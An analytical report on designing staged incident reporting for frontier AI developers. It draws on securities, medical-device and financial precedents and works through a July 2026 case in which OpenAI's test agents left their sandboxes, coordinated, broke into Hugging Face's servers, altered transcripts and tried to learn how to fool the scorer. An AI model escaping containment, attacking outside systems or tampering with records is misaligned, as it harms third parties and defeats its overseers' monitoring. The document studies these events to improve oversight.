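A status code shows that a fact is missing, but it doesn't oblige the developer to send the fact later. US securities law does require companies to supply missing facts about serious cyber incidents. Companies listed in the US disclose these incidents to investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, usually before they have finished investigating. Gerding (2024), a statement by a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is mainly about when companies should use the item, but it also quotes the relevant instruction. The full wording is in the law firm Debevoise's comparison of the draft and final rules (2023).

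If a company hasn't determined a required fact by the deadline, or can't obtain it, the instruction requires the company to say so in the filing. The company must then determine the fact "without unreasonable delay" and file an amendment within four business days of doing so, or of the information becoming available.

Companies do file these amendments. V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, amended its filing on 18 January 2024 to add information about the scope, nature and impact of an attack (Debevoise, 2025). River Financial Corp filed its first notice on 25 June 2026 and amended it three times in the next five weeks, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a company that sells access to SEC filings.

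Moran's bill would also require supplemental reports on the event and the steps the developer is taking to reduce the risk. But these are due "as additional material information" becomes available, with no deadline, so a developer could withhold an important finding for weeks and argue that it was still checking it. The Secretary could fix this by adopting the SEC's deadline of four business days.

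Correcting a mistake needs its own rule, because a rule for adding missing facts doesn't cover facts that were reported wrongly. FDA's form has a block for corrected data. If a hospital reports that a patient died and the manufacturer's investigation finds that the patient lived, the manufacturer explains the conflict there instead of changing the outcome without explanation. FDA also numbers follow-up reports in order so readers can tell which is the latest.

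An AI developer might be required to correct any materially wrong statement within four business days of discovering the error, and to give the date it found out. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the access to credentials within days of discovering it, and Services Australia would have known how long those passwords and keys had been at risk without a warning.

### Fields that become compulsory over time

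In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a model incident report form for banks and other financial companies. *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items of information, 39 of which are never compulsory. The other 48 become compulsory in stages. An unofficial website about the form, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange* (2025), counts 19 compulsory items in the initial report, 33 in an intermediate report and all 48 in the final one.

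The FSB gives two reasons for keeping the first report short. In the first hours, a company may be unable to tell what kind of incident it is facing, and a long form would distract it from bringing the incident under control. The website gives the method of discovery as an example. A company may leave this out at first, because it may not have confirmed how it found the problem, but must include it from the intermediate report onwards. It does not have to give the type of incident, such as a data breach, until it has resolved the incident.

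FIRE has several other features that would suit AI incidents:

- **The stage of the report and the state of the incident are separate fields.** A report is initial, intermediate or final, while an incident is open, resolved or closed. The form rejects a final report on an open incident. If the company has already resolved the incident when it first reports, it has to supply the intermediate fields at once, since there is no longer an emergency to excuse a thin report.
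- **One reference number follows the incident.** The title can change as the company learns more, and the number still connects the reports.
- **Each report lists what has changed since the last one,** including the steps the company has taken and plans to take. By combining these lists, an official can reconstruct a timeline of the whole response.

GFMA (2024), a trade association for large financial firms, worried that regulators with light requirements might make the FSB form's optional fields compulsory, and argued that the FSB should cut the form to the minimum number of fields. The FSB reduced the number of fields after its consultation. It also warned regulators against adding to companies' difficulties at the start of an incident, but it still allows them to make any optional item compulsory at any stage. An AI regulator could address this concern by writing a maximum length for the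 first report into the rule itself and leaving the later stages flexible.

FIRE sets no deadlines and is not binding until a regulator adopts it, so an AI version would need to take its deadlines from another source.

### One entry in six parts

Together, these rules suggest a standard layout for any field that the developer can't complete on the first day.

| Part | Contents | Where the idea comes from |
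|---|---|---|
| Value | The best current answer, with an estimate or range if necessary | The EU Code, which accepts approximate dates |
| Status | Confirmed, suspected, or one of the four codes for a missing answer | FDA's codes |
| Confidence | High, moderate or low, and why | The US intelligence standard for attribution |
| Basis | Which records the developer has searched, for what period, and whom it has asked | FDA's guidance |
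| Next update | A date | The EU Code's four-week cycle |
| History | Every earlier value, with the date of the change and the reason | FDA's numbered follow-ups and corrections |

A finding's status and the developer's confidence in it can differ. A developer may only suspect that an outsider used a stolen login but be highly confident in that suspicion, because it checked the employee's travel records and found that she wasn't in the country the login came from.

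Few fields need all six parts in a 24-hour notice. The value, the status and the date of the next update would be enough, and the developer can add the rest in its second report.

### A possible theft of weights, in three reports

Suppose at 09.10 on Monday 5 April, an engineer at an AI developer opens an automatic alert that has been waiting since Saturday. About 900 gigabytes have left a server that stores the weights of an unreleased model. Whoever moved the data used the login of a colleague, who says she was abroad. The weights take up 1,200 gigabytes, and the server also holds other files. The log that would show which files left will take three days to recover.

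The developer can already reasonably believe that someone has copied its weights. Moran's bill would give it until 12 April to report, and the EU Code until 10 April. If the law required certainty, the reporting period would start only when the file log arrived on 8 April. The laws in California, New York and Illinois wouldn't require a report, because nobody has died or been injured.

This developer sends reports after 24 hours, 7 days and 60 days. The table leaves out the four-weekly updates that the Code would require in between.

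| Field | 24 hours (6 April) | 7 days (12 April) | 60 days (4 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 April. Estimate. | 3 April, 01.50. Confirmed, from logs that begin on 2 April. | Corrected to 1 April, 22.40. We found an earlier, smaller transfer. |
| Discovery | 5 April, 09.10. Confirmed. Staff hadn't read an alert from 3 April, 03.30. | No change | No change |
| Data copied | 900 gigabytes. Contents: no information yet. | Three-quarters of one model's weights. Confirmed. | All of that model's weights. Corrected on 22 April. |
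| Who did it | No information yet. The login belongs to an employee who says she was abroad. | Suspected outsider with a stolen login. Low confidence. | Outsider, very likely. Name: asked but unavailable. The hosting company won't identify its customer without a court order. |
| Part played by a model | No information yet. One of our coding agents was running on the same server. | Not applicable. The agent's complete log shows that it moved no files. | No change |
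| Safeguards | Monitor worked. Nobody read its alert for two days. | Added: the login had access that the employee no longer needed. | Added: the monitor ignores transfers under 500 gigabytes, so it missed the first one. |
| Root cause | No information yet. Next update 12 April. | Potential: the employee kept her access when she changed teams. | Known: we had no procedure for removing access when staff changed teams. |
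| Is anyone running a copy? | No information yet | Unlikely, because a quarter of the weights are missing. Low confidence. | Unknown. The files moved to a second outside server on 4 April and we can't trace them further. Please assume that someone can run the model. |
| What we ask of you | Today: ask the hosting company to preserve the outside server. Address attached. | Same request for any linked accounts | Obtain a court order for the customer's name. Send the attached indicators to other developers. |

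The request in the first column is the most urgent item in the three reports, because by 4 June the hosting company might have erased the server and rented it to someone else. The developer could make the request without knowing what the files were.

The developer would have been guessing if it had answered "Not applicable" on the first day. The EU definition of exfiltration includes a model copying its own weights, so the developer had to read the agent's log before ruling out exfiltration.

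The entry for the copied data changed the most. In full, it would look like this:

| Part | 24 hours | 7 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 900 gigabytes from a server that holds weights | 900 of the model's 1,200 gigabytes | All 1,200 gigabytes |
| Status | Amount confirmed. Contents: no information yet. | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Confidence | High for the amount, from network records | High, because the file log matches the network records | High, because the two transfers together match the size of the weights |
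| Basis | Network traffic since 2 April | File log since 2 April. We haven't searched earlier logs. | Network and file logs since 1 January |
| Next update | 9 April | 23 April | None planned. We will report within four business days if we learn more about the copy. |
| History | First entry | Contents identified on 8 April, reported on 9 April | Earlier transfer found on 20 April, correction sent on 22 April |

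The seven-day entry was wrong even though the developer had marked it "confirmed". An official might have read that a quarter of the weights were missing, concluded that the thief had nothing usable, and turned to other work. The developer limited the damage by disclosing that it hadn't searched the earlier logs, so a careful official could have asked about them. It also limited the damage by sending the correction two days after finding the mistake, without waiting for the next scheduled report. A more cautious developer would have written "at least 900 gigabytes".

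### Do early reports do harm?

The engineers who could answer an official's questions are usually the people trying to stop the incident. Staged reporting can take more of their time, since it replaces one document with several. The best solution is to keep the first notice short enough for a lawyer or manager to send after five minutes with an engineer. It would need the developer's name, one sentence on what seems to have happened, whether the incident is continuing, any urgent request and a phone number. FIRE also lets a company address one report to several authorities, which would help a developer that must notify Washington, Sacramento and Brussels.

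A short notice doesn't help much if the agency replies with forty questions. The rule should therefore restrain the agency too, for example by limiting it in the first three days to questions whose answers could help reduce immediate harm.

Early reports can also mislead people. The SEC saw this when companies announced cyber incidents under Item 1.05 before deciding whether they were important. Gerding encouraged them to use a different part of Form 8-K, so that investors wouldn't overestimate how serious an incident was, according to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Item 1.05 Is for Cybersecurity Incidents*. Stryker, a medical technology company, disclosed an incident that way in March 2026 and said it hadn't yet determined the likely impact. It didn't later file under Item 1.05.

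The objection is weaker for a confidential report to an agency. Investors may trade on a headline within minutes, but an official can read the status column and call the developer. But the seven-day report in the invented case shows that officials can also be misled, and that a reassuring mistake can be more dangerous than an alarming one. The form should also have a "withdrawn" status for false alarms. If the developer had learned from the file log that the 900 gigabytes were a routine backup, it should have been able to cancel the report without leaving an incident on the record.

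Corrections have to reach everyone who received the mistaken report. FIRE has fields for the authorities that received earlier reports on the same incident, any authority that forwards a report, and the authorities it forwards the report to. Without such a list, a developer might correct its report to the Secretary of Commerce while another agency kept relying on the first version.

The most serious objection is that a developer could use "no information yet" to hide whatever embarrasses it. A company that suspects a rushed launch caused an incident could leave the root cause open for months without technically lying. FDA's approach is useful here because it requires a manufacturer to explain in its files why it couldn't obtain each missing piece of required information. FDA doesn't set a number of attempts, but it expects a "good faith effort". Phoning a hospital at an hour when nobody can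 answer doesn't count. If phone calls fail, FDA expects the company to write and specify a date for the reply. If a hospital keeps the faulty device, the manufacturer can't close its file for that reason alone and should examine similar events and its own production records instead.

An AI developer could be required to give the same account of its efforts, which is why the six-part entry includes the basis. An entry such as "Root cause: no information yet" would then need a line like "we have interviewed two of the five engineers involved and will interview the others by 20 April". A developer that hadn't started investigating would have to say so or make a false statement.

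A developer could still avoid detection by deliberately searching badly and describing the search in confident terms, but an agency could compare companies over several years. If most developers found a root cause within 60 days and one was still reporting "no information yet" after six months in every case, officials would know which company to question first.

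## Confidentiality, legal protection and the cost of reporting

In the invented theft of weights, the developer's final report gave the root cause as "we had no procedure for removing access when staff changed teams". Officials need that detail, but it would also help anyone suing the company. If an opponent in court could obtain the report, the developer's lawyers will probably suggest something vaguer when they review the draft, such as "an access control issue". How much a developer writes therefore depends partly on who else can read the report and what they can do with it.

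### The protections in Rep. Moran's bill

Subsection (d) of the U.S. House text of Rep. Moran's bill would exempt reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local public records laws. A company could also send a document to the Secretary of Commerce without waiving trade secret protection or legal privilege, which lets it withhold its lawyers' advice and the work they prepare for a lawsuit. Without that clause, a company that gave the government its lawyers' analysis of an incident might lose the right to withhold it from a plaintiff later.

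The bill would also bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, or from demanding a copy through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. The same protection would cover drafts, emails and other material that the developer created solely to prepare the report. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

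There are three exceptions:

- Any agency can use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- The Secretary can use it to check whether the developer met its reporting duties, and to enforce them.
- Everyone remains liable for the incident itself, if the proof comes from information obtained independently of the report.

Suppose a patient who missed her insulin in the pharmacy case sues the developer of the AI agent. She could obtain the log of the command that wiped the orders, because it existed for reasons other than the report. She couldn't obtain the developer's table of root causes if the company wrote it only for the report. Whether she could obtain the results of the reruns depends on why they were done. If engineers ran them to decide how to repair the agent, the results are ordinary business records. If a lawyer ordered them solely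 for the report, she couldn't obtain them, and she couldn't repeat the reruns herself because she has no copy of the old model.

If a report reveals an open internet connection in a test environment, an order to stop testing could count as preventing a risk, which the bill allows, or as regulating the developer, which it forbids. The bill protects only the company that files the report. If a developer's report blames a supplier, the bill would keep the report out of a lawsuit against the developer but apparently not out of one against the supplier.

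### California and Illinois

Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but their reporting sections don't protect privilege or bar anyone from using a report in court. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets only the Attorney General sue for the act's fines, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation, but it leaves existing legal remedies intact, so an injured patient could still sue on other legal grounds and ask the court for the report.

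Illinois officials may pass incident reports to the same kinds of state and federal bodies as California officials may. Before doing so, officials in both states must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. The rules are tighter for summaries of risk from internal use. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries, and neither state lists them among the reports that officials may pass on.

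Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because they expect the first signs of a national security problem to come from unreleased models. Companies may have pressed for the restriction, since the summaries describe their most valuable unreleased products. But a state could let its officials send a summary to one named federal office without giving every agency access to it.

If Congress passed Moran's bill, a developer would have a reason to write two versions of the same report. The Secretary could not use the federal version to regulate the developer, but the Illinois version would go directly to the Attorney General with no such limit. A cautious lawyer would therefore send the full analysis to the Secretary and only the "short and plain statement" to Illinois.

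### Candour against accountability

The main argument for legal protection is that people leave things out of reports when they fear legal consequences. According to Wei and Heim, individuals and companies commonly give fear of liability and legal uncertainty as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law protected the reports from discovery. Firms that expect their reports to be used in court may also deliberately keep fewer records, which hurts both investigators and victims.

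The argument against immunity is that the report may be the best account anyone has of what went wrong. If it couldn't be used against the developer, a person injured by the company's carelessness would have to reconstruct that account from logs she may not understand. A regulator who read that staff had ignored the same alert for a year couldn't use that admission to fine the developer. Wei and Heim also describe how product manufacturers have concealed defects through confidential settlements and broad protective orders, which restrict what the parties to a lawsuit can reveal. Immunity could give AI companies another way to keep defects from the public.

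The evidence that legal protection encourages candour comes mostly from individuals who choose whether to report, such as pilots and doctors. Moran's bill would instead protect companies that are required to report. It would also fine them up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a company that files 30 days late could in theory owe $60 million. But fines work best against missing or late reports. Officials can rarely tell when a report leaves out a paragraph on causes, so legal protection is most useful for encouraging companies to include one.

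This favours a middle course, in which the law protects the developer's analysis but not the underlying facts. Moran's third exception partly does this, though the bill doesn't define "independently". If an official learned from a report that an alert went unread and then demanded the alert log, the developer could argue that the official knew to ask only because of the report. A clearer rule would keep any record the developer would have had without the report available to courts and regulators, even if the report mentions it. The rule would also have to require the developer to keep those records, since a victim can't use a deleted log.

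Australia plans to reduce penalties for developers that report on time. This gives companies some reason to come forward without limiting the evidence victims can use. But it rewards speed more than candour, since a developer could qualify with a prompt report that contains almost no information. The reduction should also depend on what the developer discloses in later reports.

### What nine industries suggest

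Wei and Heim base their advice on American reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They suggest that a government wanting both learning and accountability may need a separate channel for each.

Regulators usually run mandatory channels, which generally cover severe harm such as deaths and serious injuries. These channels can produce a great deal of information. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database come from manufacturers that are legally required to report. Mandatory channels also depend on careful definitions. Some US states used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies failed to report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell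 by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

Voluntary channels can collect reports that a mandate misses, including near misses and problems noticed by employees, customers or outside researchers. Researchers agree that a government shouldn't punish people for reporting their own near misses, because nobody was hurt. Moran's bill comes close to that principle by restricting the use of near-miss reports, though it would make them compulsory. The state laws neither require near-miss reports nor restrict their use.

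An agency that can't issue fines can win trust more easily, as NASA did with pilots. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports, because a long list of incidents makes them look bad. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but doesn't regulate anyone. It lets companies and outside experts take part in its investigations, and they have an incentive to do so because they gain access to the findings.

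A second bill in Congress would add a voluntary reporting channel for AI. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, build a national database of AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so its role would resemble NASA's more than the Illinois Attorney General's. The two bills would fit together reasonably well, with mandatory reports of serious events going to the Secretary of Commerce and voluntary reports of smaller flaws going to NIST.

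Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of aviation's voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Close cooperation between an agency and the companies it oversees could also lead the agency to serve their interests. Their study leaves out security incidents such as stolen weights, and they don't claim to have shown that reporting is worth its cost.

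### Who should see which information

A developer can report an incident and still protect confidential information if different readers receive different parts of the report. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal reflects some of a developer's concerns.

| Recipient | What it would receive | Condition |
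|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | Everything, including how the developer trained the model | Able to protect, understand and act on the information |
| Other developers | Risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards, without the reporting company's name where necessary | Must contribute information of their own |
| Independent experts | Much the same as other developers | Relevant expertise and very good information security |

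An incident report to other developers would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Governments would receive the company's name, and a developer could send its most dangerous findings only to certain agencies. For example, it might send the record of a break-in to a cybersecurity agency and evidence about pathogens to a biosecurity agency.

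Kolt and colleagues concede that their categories overlap, since a new way of making a model refuse harmful requests is both a safeguard and a commercial secret. They also admit that readers can sometimes guess an anonymous company's identity. A bigger difficulty is that they list complete reports on unauthorised access to model weights among the material for other developers. Those reports could reveal a weakness that the victim hasn't fixed, so they would need a restricted annex.

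Requiring companies to share information in order to receive it would discourage free riding, but this rule suits research findings better than urgent warnings. A start-up that has never reported anything may run the same flawed software as its larger competitors, and a hospital that uses the software isn't a developer. Warnings about an ongoing attack should go to everyone at risk.

Reports may also cross borders. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. A protection in American law might then not bind a foreign regulator who has read a developer's report. Any agreement should specify whether limits on use still apply once the information is shared. Moran's bill does this for federal agencies by requiring them to observe the same limits as the Secretary.

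### The burden

A single theft of model weights that led to deaths could require reports to California, New York, Illinois, the European AI Office and, under Moran's bill, the Secretary of Commerce. Reporting rules already overlap in American cybersecurity, where Wei and Heim cite a government count of at least 45 federal requirements across 22 agencies, some of them duplicates. Companies waste time complying with so many requirements, and officials can't easily combine the reports.

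Moran's bill directs the Secretary to minimise duplication as far as practicable, but this covers only the Secretary's own rules. The longer version of Wei and Heim's study describes a more practical remedy, based on the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes a single report of an oil spill, a railway accident or suspicious activity at sea and sends it to the agencies responsible. An AI equivalent could accept one report and pass it to each state and federal office entitled to it, if the states agreed to treat this as compliance.

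Broad definitions create a different burden by increasing the number of reports. Moran's bill would cover any behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to get round its safeguards, except behaviour that certain tests are designed to provoke. In September 2026, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of its models' work. If one in a million contained such behaviour, the company would owe 481 reports, each within seven days. Most would concern trivial attempts, and an official reading them in order of arrival could easily miss a serious one.

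A higher threshold would reduce the number of reports but might exclude small incidents that are early signs of larger ones. A better rule would require an individual report for any incident that reached an outside system or continued after the developer tried to stop it, and a monthly table for the rest. The table would need only the type of behaviour, the number of cases and the model version.

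Kolt and colleagues warn that some small developers may lack the resources to collect and document what a report requires, and suggest that governments help them. Moran's bill could cover quite small companies, because it applies to anyone who modifies an existing model enough to bring it over the Secretary's threshold. A ten-person firm that adapts a freely available model might have no lawyer and no security team. It should still report a dangerous event, but it could have a shorter form and a government engineer to help fill it in. The bill lets the Secretary consider good faith and other mitigating factors when setting a fine, which could keep an honest mistake from ruining such a firm.

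Arnold and Llerena propose short notices during an emergency and anonymised, combined reports to reduce the burden for everyone. They also favour regular reports on unreleased models, which would save time and remove the temptation to rush a safety assessment before a launch. Laws should set a minimum standard for risk assessments, because a company that has to report only what its assessments find has a reason to assess less.

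They think developers might be allowed more time to report to government even after an event like the Hugging Face breach. That is reasonable for an analysis of causes, but the victim needs to be told at once. A thorough quarterly report would have done little to help Services Australia while its server was still open to intruders. A law that gives developers more time to report to officials should therefore keep a short deadline for telling anyone whose systems the model has entered.

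### Questions that no form anticipates

Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have narrow rulemaking authority. An agency could then add new fields and stop requiring reports of kinds of incident it already understands well. Dropping those reports would reduce the burden of reporting over time, whereas a list fixed in law usually only gets longer.

Rules still can't specify every detail in advance. After the Hugging Face breach, outside experts wanted to know how difficult the sandbox was to escape, how much effort it took to stop the agents and when OpenAI would restart its tests, and few legislators would have thought of those questions beforehand. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities often won't know which details they need until after a serious event, and should have investigative powers to obtain them. They suggest that independent auditors could do much of the careful fact-finding.

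The Secretary's powers under Moran's bill could be quite broad in practice, even though they are limited to enforcing the reporting duty. A developer would have to report every cause it knows of, so the Secretary could demand internal emails to check whether it had left one out. But the Secretary would have no clear power to make a developer look for causes it didn't know about.

The limits on use could also conflict with investigative powers. The bill protects information "submitted" under its reporting section, which also contains the Secretary's power to demand records. If a court ruled that records handed over on demand count as submitted, a developer under investigation could keep regulators from using its most damaging emails against it by handing them over. Congress could prevent this by limiting the protection to the report and the analysis prepared for it.

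## A worked example: the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

From Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The victim, the developer and an outside team have each published an account, so the case can be used to test how a developer would fill in an incident report over time.

### What happened

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such work and ran the agents in sandboxes.

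According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents reached the internet on 8 July. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' access credentials already exposed online and shared them with the others. At 04.38 UTC on 11 July, an agent first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server. By the end of 13 July, the agents had run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and messaging system.

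Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and told the public about the breach three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model the system used. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network, and staff began stopping the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced the connection in a joint effort with Hugging Face.

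Two longer accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's has 37 pages and the other has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the longer one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

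OpenAI's report also revealed that staff had seen signs of trouble well before the breach:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test but advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary.
- **5 July.** After an internal server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

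The agents were back on the internet on 8 July. OpenAI says this happened because the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand the significance of the message board.

### The report at three dates

The table shows what the public knew on each date. The first column is based on the victim's account, because no developer had yet come forward.

| Field | 16 July | 21 July | 26 August |
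|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Known: over a weekend. Unknown: exact dates. | Unknown: exact dates. | Known: 11 to 13 July. OpenAI had an alert on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July. |
| Actor | Known: an autonomous agent system. Unknown: which model, and who ran it. | Known: OpenAI's own models under test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. | Known: about 700 agents, with the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity. |
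| Vector and vulnerability | Known: a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run the attacker's code. Unknown: where the attack began. | Known: also an unknown flaw that let the agents leave their sandbox. | Known: also exposed credentials, and misuse of customers' accounts or software at two other services. |
| Safeguard failure | Unknown on the developer's side. | Known: classifiers deliberately off, sandbox bypassed. Unknown: earlier alerts. | Known: no monitoring of the models' reasoning in these tests, and three earlier warnings that didn't lead staff to end the danger. |
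| Cause | Unknown. | Suspected: the models were looking for answers to the test. | Suspected: impossible tasks, training that rewarded cheating, and agents that influenced one another. |
| Harm | Known: access to some internal data and several credentials. Unknown: effect on customers. | Known: as on 16 July. Unknown: whether any harm was continuing. | Known: 41 servers, four code repositories, some private datasets and many credentials. Unknown: whether outsiders saw private data that agents put in public datasets. |
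| Response | Known: Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced credentials and told law enforcement. Unknown: the developer's response. | Known: the two companies were working together. Unknown: when tests would restart. | Known: OpenAI stopped the tests, shut down the research model and expanded its monitoring. Unknown: a full restart date. |

Even the dates took a long time to establish. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed exactly when the attack happened. OpenAI needed the exact dates to show how long the intrusion had gone unnoticed.

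Several cells in the last column rely only on OpenAI's account. The METR and Redwood team did not assess the safeguards, the extent of the damage or OpenAI's response, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. "Known" in those cells means that OpenAI had made a definite statement, which an official might want to check.

The causes are still "suspected" because OpenAI inferred them from reviews after the event. It found, for example, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. That is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed. A stronger test would be to rerun the evaluation without those tasks and see how often agents still looked for a way out.

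### What OpenAI could have known

Much of the information about the breach was already in OpenAI's records on 16 July, although nobody had connected it to Hugging Face. A public timeline makes the facts seem to have arrived more gradually than they did.

| Field | What some OpenAI staff knew on 16 July | What its records already contained |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Agents had compromised an internal server by early July | Times of the agents' actions against Hugging Face |
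| Actor | Agents under test were responsible for that compromise | The agents' messages about the attack |
| Vector and vulnerability | One flaw, which OpenAI had reported to the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July | Evidence of further flaws, and of exposed credentials in use |
| Safeguard failure | The warnings of late May, 27 June and 5 July | Internet access from 8 July onwards |
| Cause | Nothing established | Results showing that no model had solved the 198 tasks |
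| Harm | An outage on an OpenAI server | Hugging Face credentials, and a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account |
| Response | The server was new and the tests had resumed | Tests continuing after the attack |

It would be unfair to say OpenAI knew all this on 16 July, because its logs were huge and staff could find the right entries much more easily once they knew what to look for. But the company could have reported the 5 July compromise that week, with an account of the earlier warnings. Its agents entered Hugging Face six days after that compromise.

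The two companies matched their findings in one exchange of technical details. When OpenAI called on 20 July, Hugging Face said its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account where OpenAI had found the agents' files. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement by 16 July. If an agency had sent those indicators of compromise to every frontier developer that day, OpenAI might have identified its agents before 19 July, when they gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters and read 956 stored secrets.

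The form should give 20 July as the discovery date for the breach, since that is when staff connected it to their models. It should also list the three earlier warnings, because a team had learned of the agents' first unauthorised internet access almost eight weeks earlier. Without those entries, readers would see only that the company noticed suspicious activity and traced it to Hugging Face within a day.

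### From an unknown agent to the developer's own models

On 16 July Hugging Face wondered whether the attacker had used a jailbroken commercial model or an openly available one without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, but Hugging Face had labelled the model "not known", so it did not have to withdraw anything in its disclosure when OpenAI came forward.

The correction changed what officials could do. While the attacker was unidentified, it might have struck another platform at any time, so other companies needed indicators to search for. Once OpenAI had identified itself, the most urgent request was for it to stop every copy of the models involved. That took longer than the first announcement suggested: OpenAI shut down the known work involving that family of research models by 23 July, but found another saved copy and shut it down on 29 July.

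Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was not clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. The actor entries on the form would match those for the Medicare portal, listing OpenAI as the party behind the models and no hostile outsider.

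### From stealing answers to understanding the scorer

Here, an AI system's "motive" means the purpose that investigators inferred from the agents' actions, messages and written reasoning.

Hugging Face published a technical timeline later in July, based on about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test solutions. Hugging Face could see agents searching its systems for benchmark files, and theft of the answers was the obvious explanation.

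The METR and Redwood team could also read the agents' messages and reasoning, and reached a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues write that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked and help them fool it.

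OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also names this as a main reason for the attack, but adds that concern about the scorer kept many agents working on the attack after they already had the right flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents had found the flag, so the attack could not have improved those agents' scores.

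The METR reading seems better supported because it explains why agents that could already produce the answers kept attacking. But the team analysed most of the material with AI tools that it describes as often unreliable, and its data lacked a small part of the activity. The 700 agents also may not all have had the same purpose.

The change matters to the recipient because it affects the remedy. If the agents were only looking for answers, a developer could protect the next test by keeping the solutions off public platforms. That would not help if agents with impossible tasks were trying to learn how to fool the scorer. The developer would need to remove those tasks or teach its models to report a task as impossible and stop. Hugging Face would also have to check records of old test runs for intruders, since these would be as attractive as the solutions.

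The motive entry on 21 July should therefore have been "suspected", with a note that the developer had not finished reading the agents' messages.

### Did any law require a report?

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July 2026. Three of its four categories of critical safety incident don't apply, because the breach caused no death or physical injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and Arnold and Llerena test the breach against its three elements:

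1. **The model used deceptive techniques to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena could not settle this in July because the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August reports show that some did. At least 20% of the agents in the METR dataset expressed interest in tampering with records of their work, and about 7% altered what a transcript showed. OpenAI itself calls such efforts "deception attempts". But both reports found that the agents' target was the automated scorer rather than human reviewers. A lawyer could argue that a scorer only measures performance. An official could reply that OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so fooling the scorer would weaken a control.
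2. **This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack practice software. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met, since the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company.
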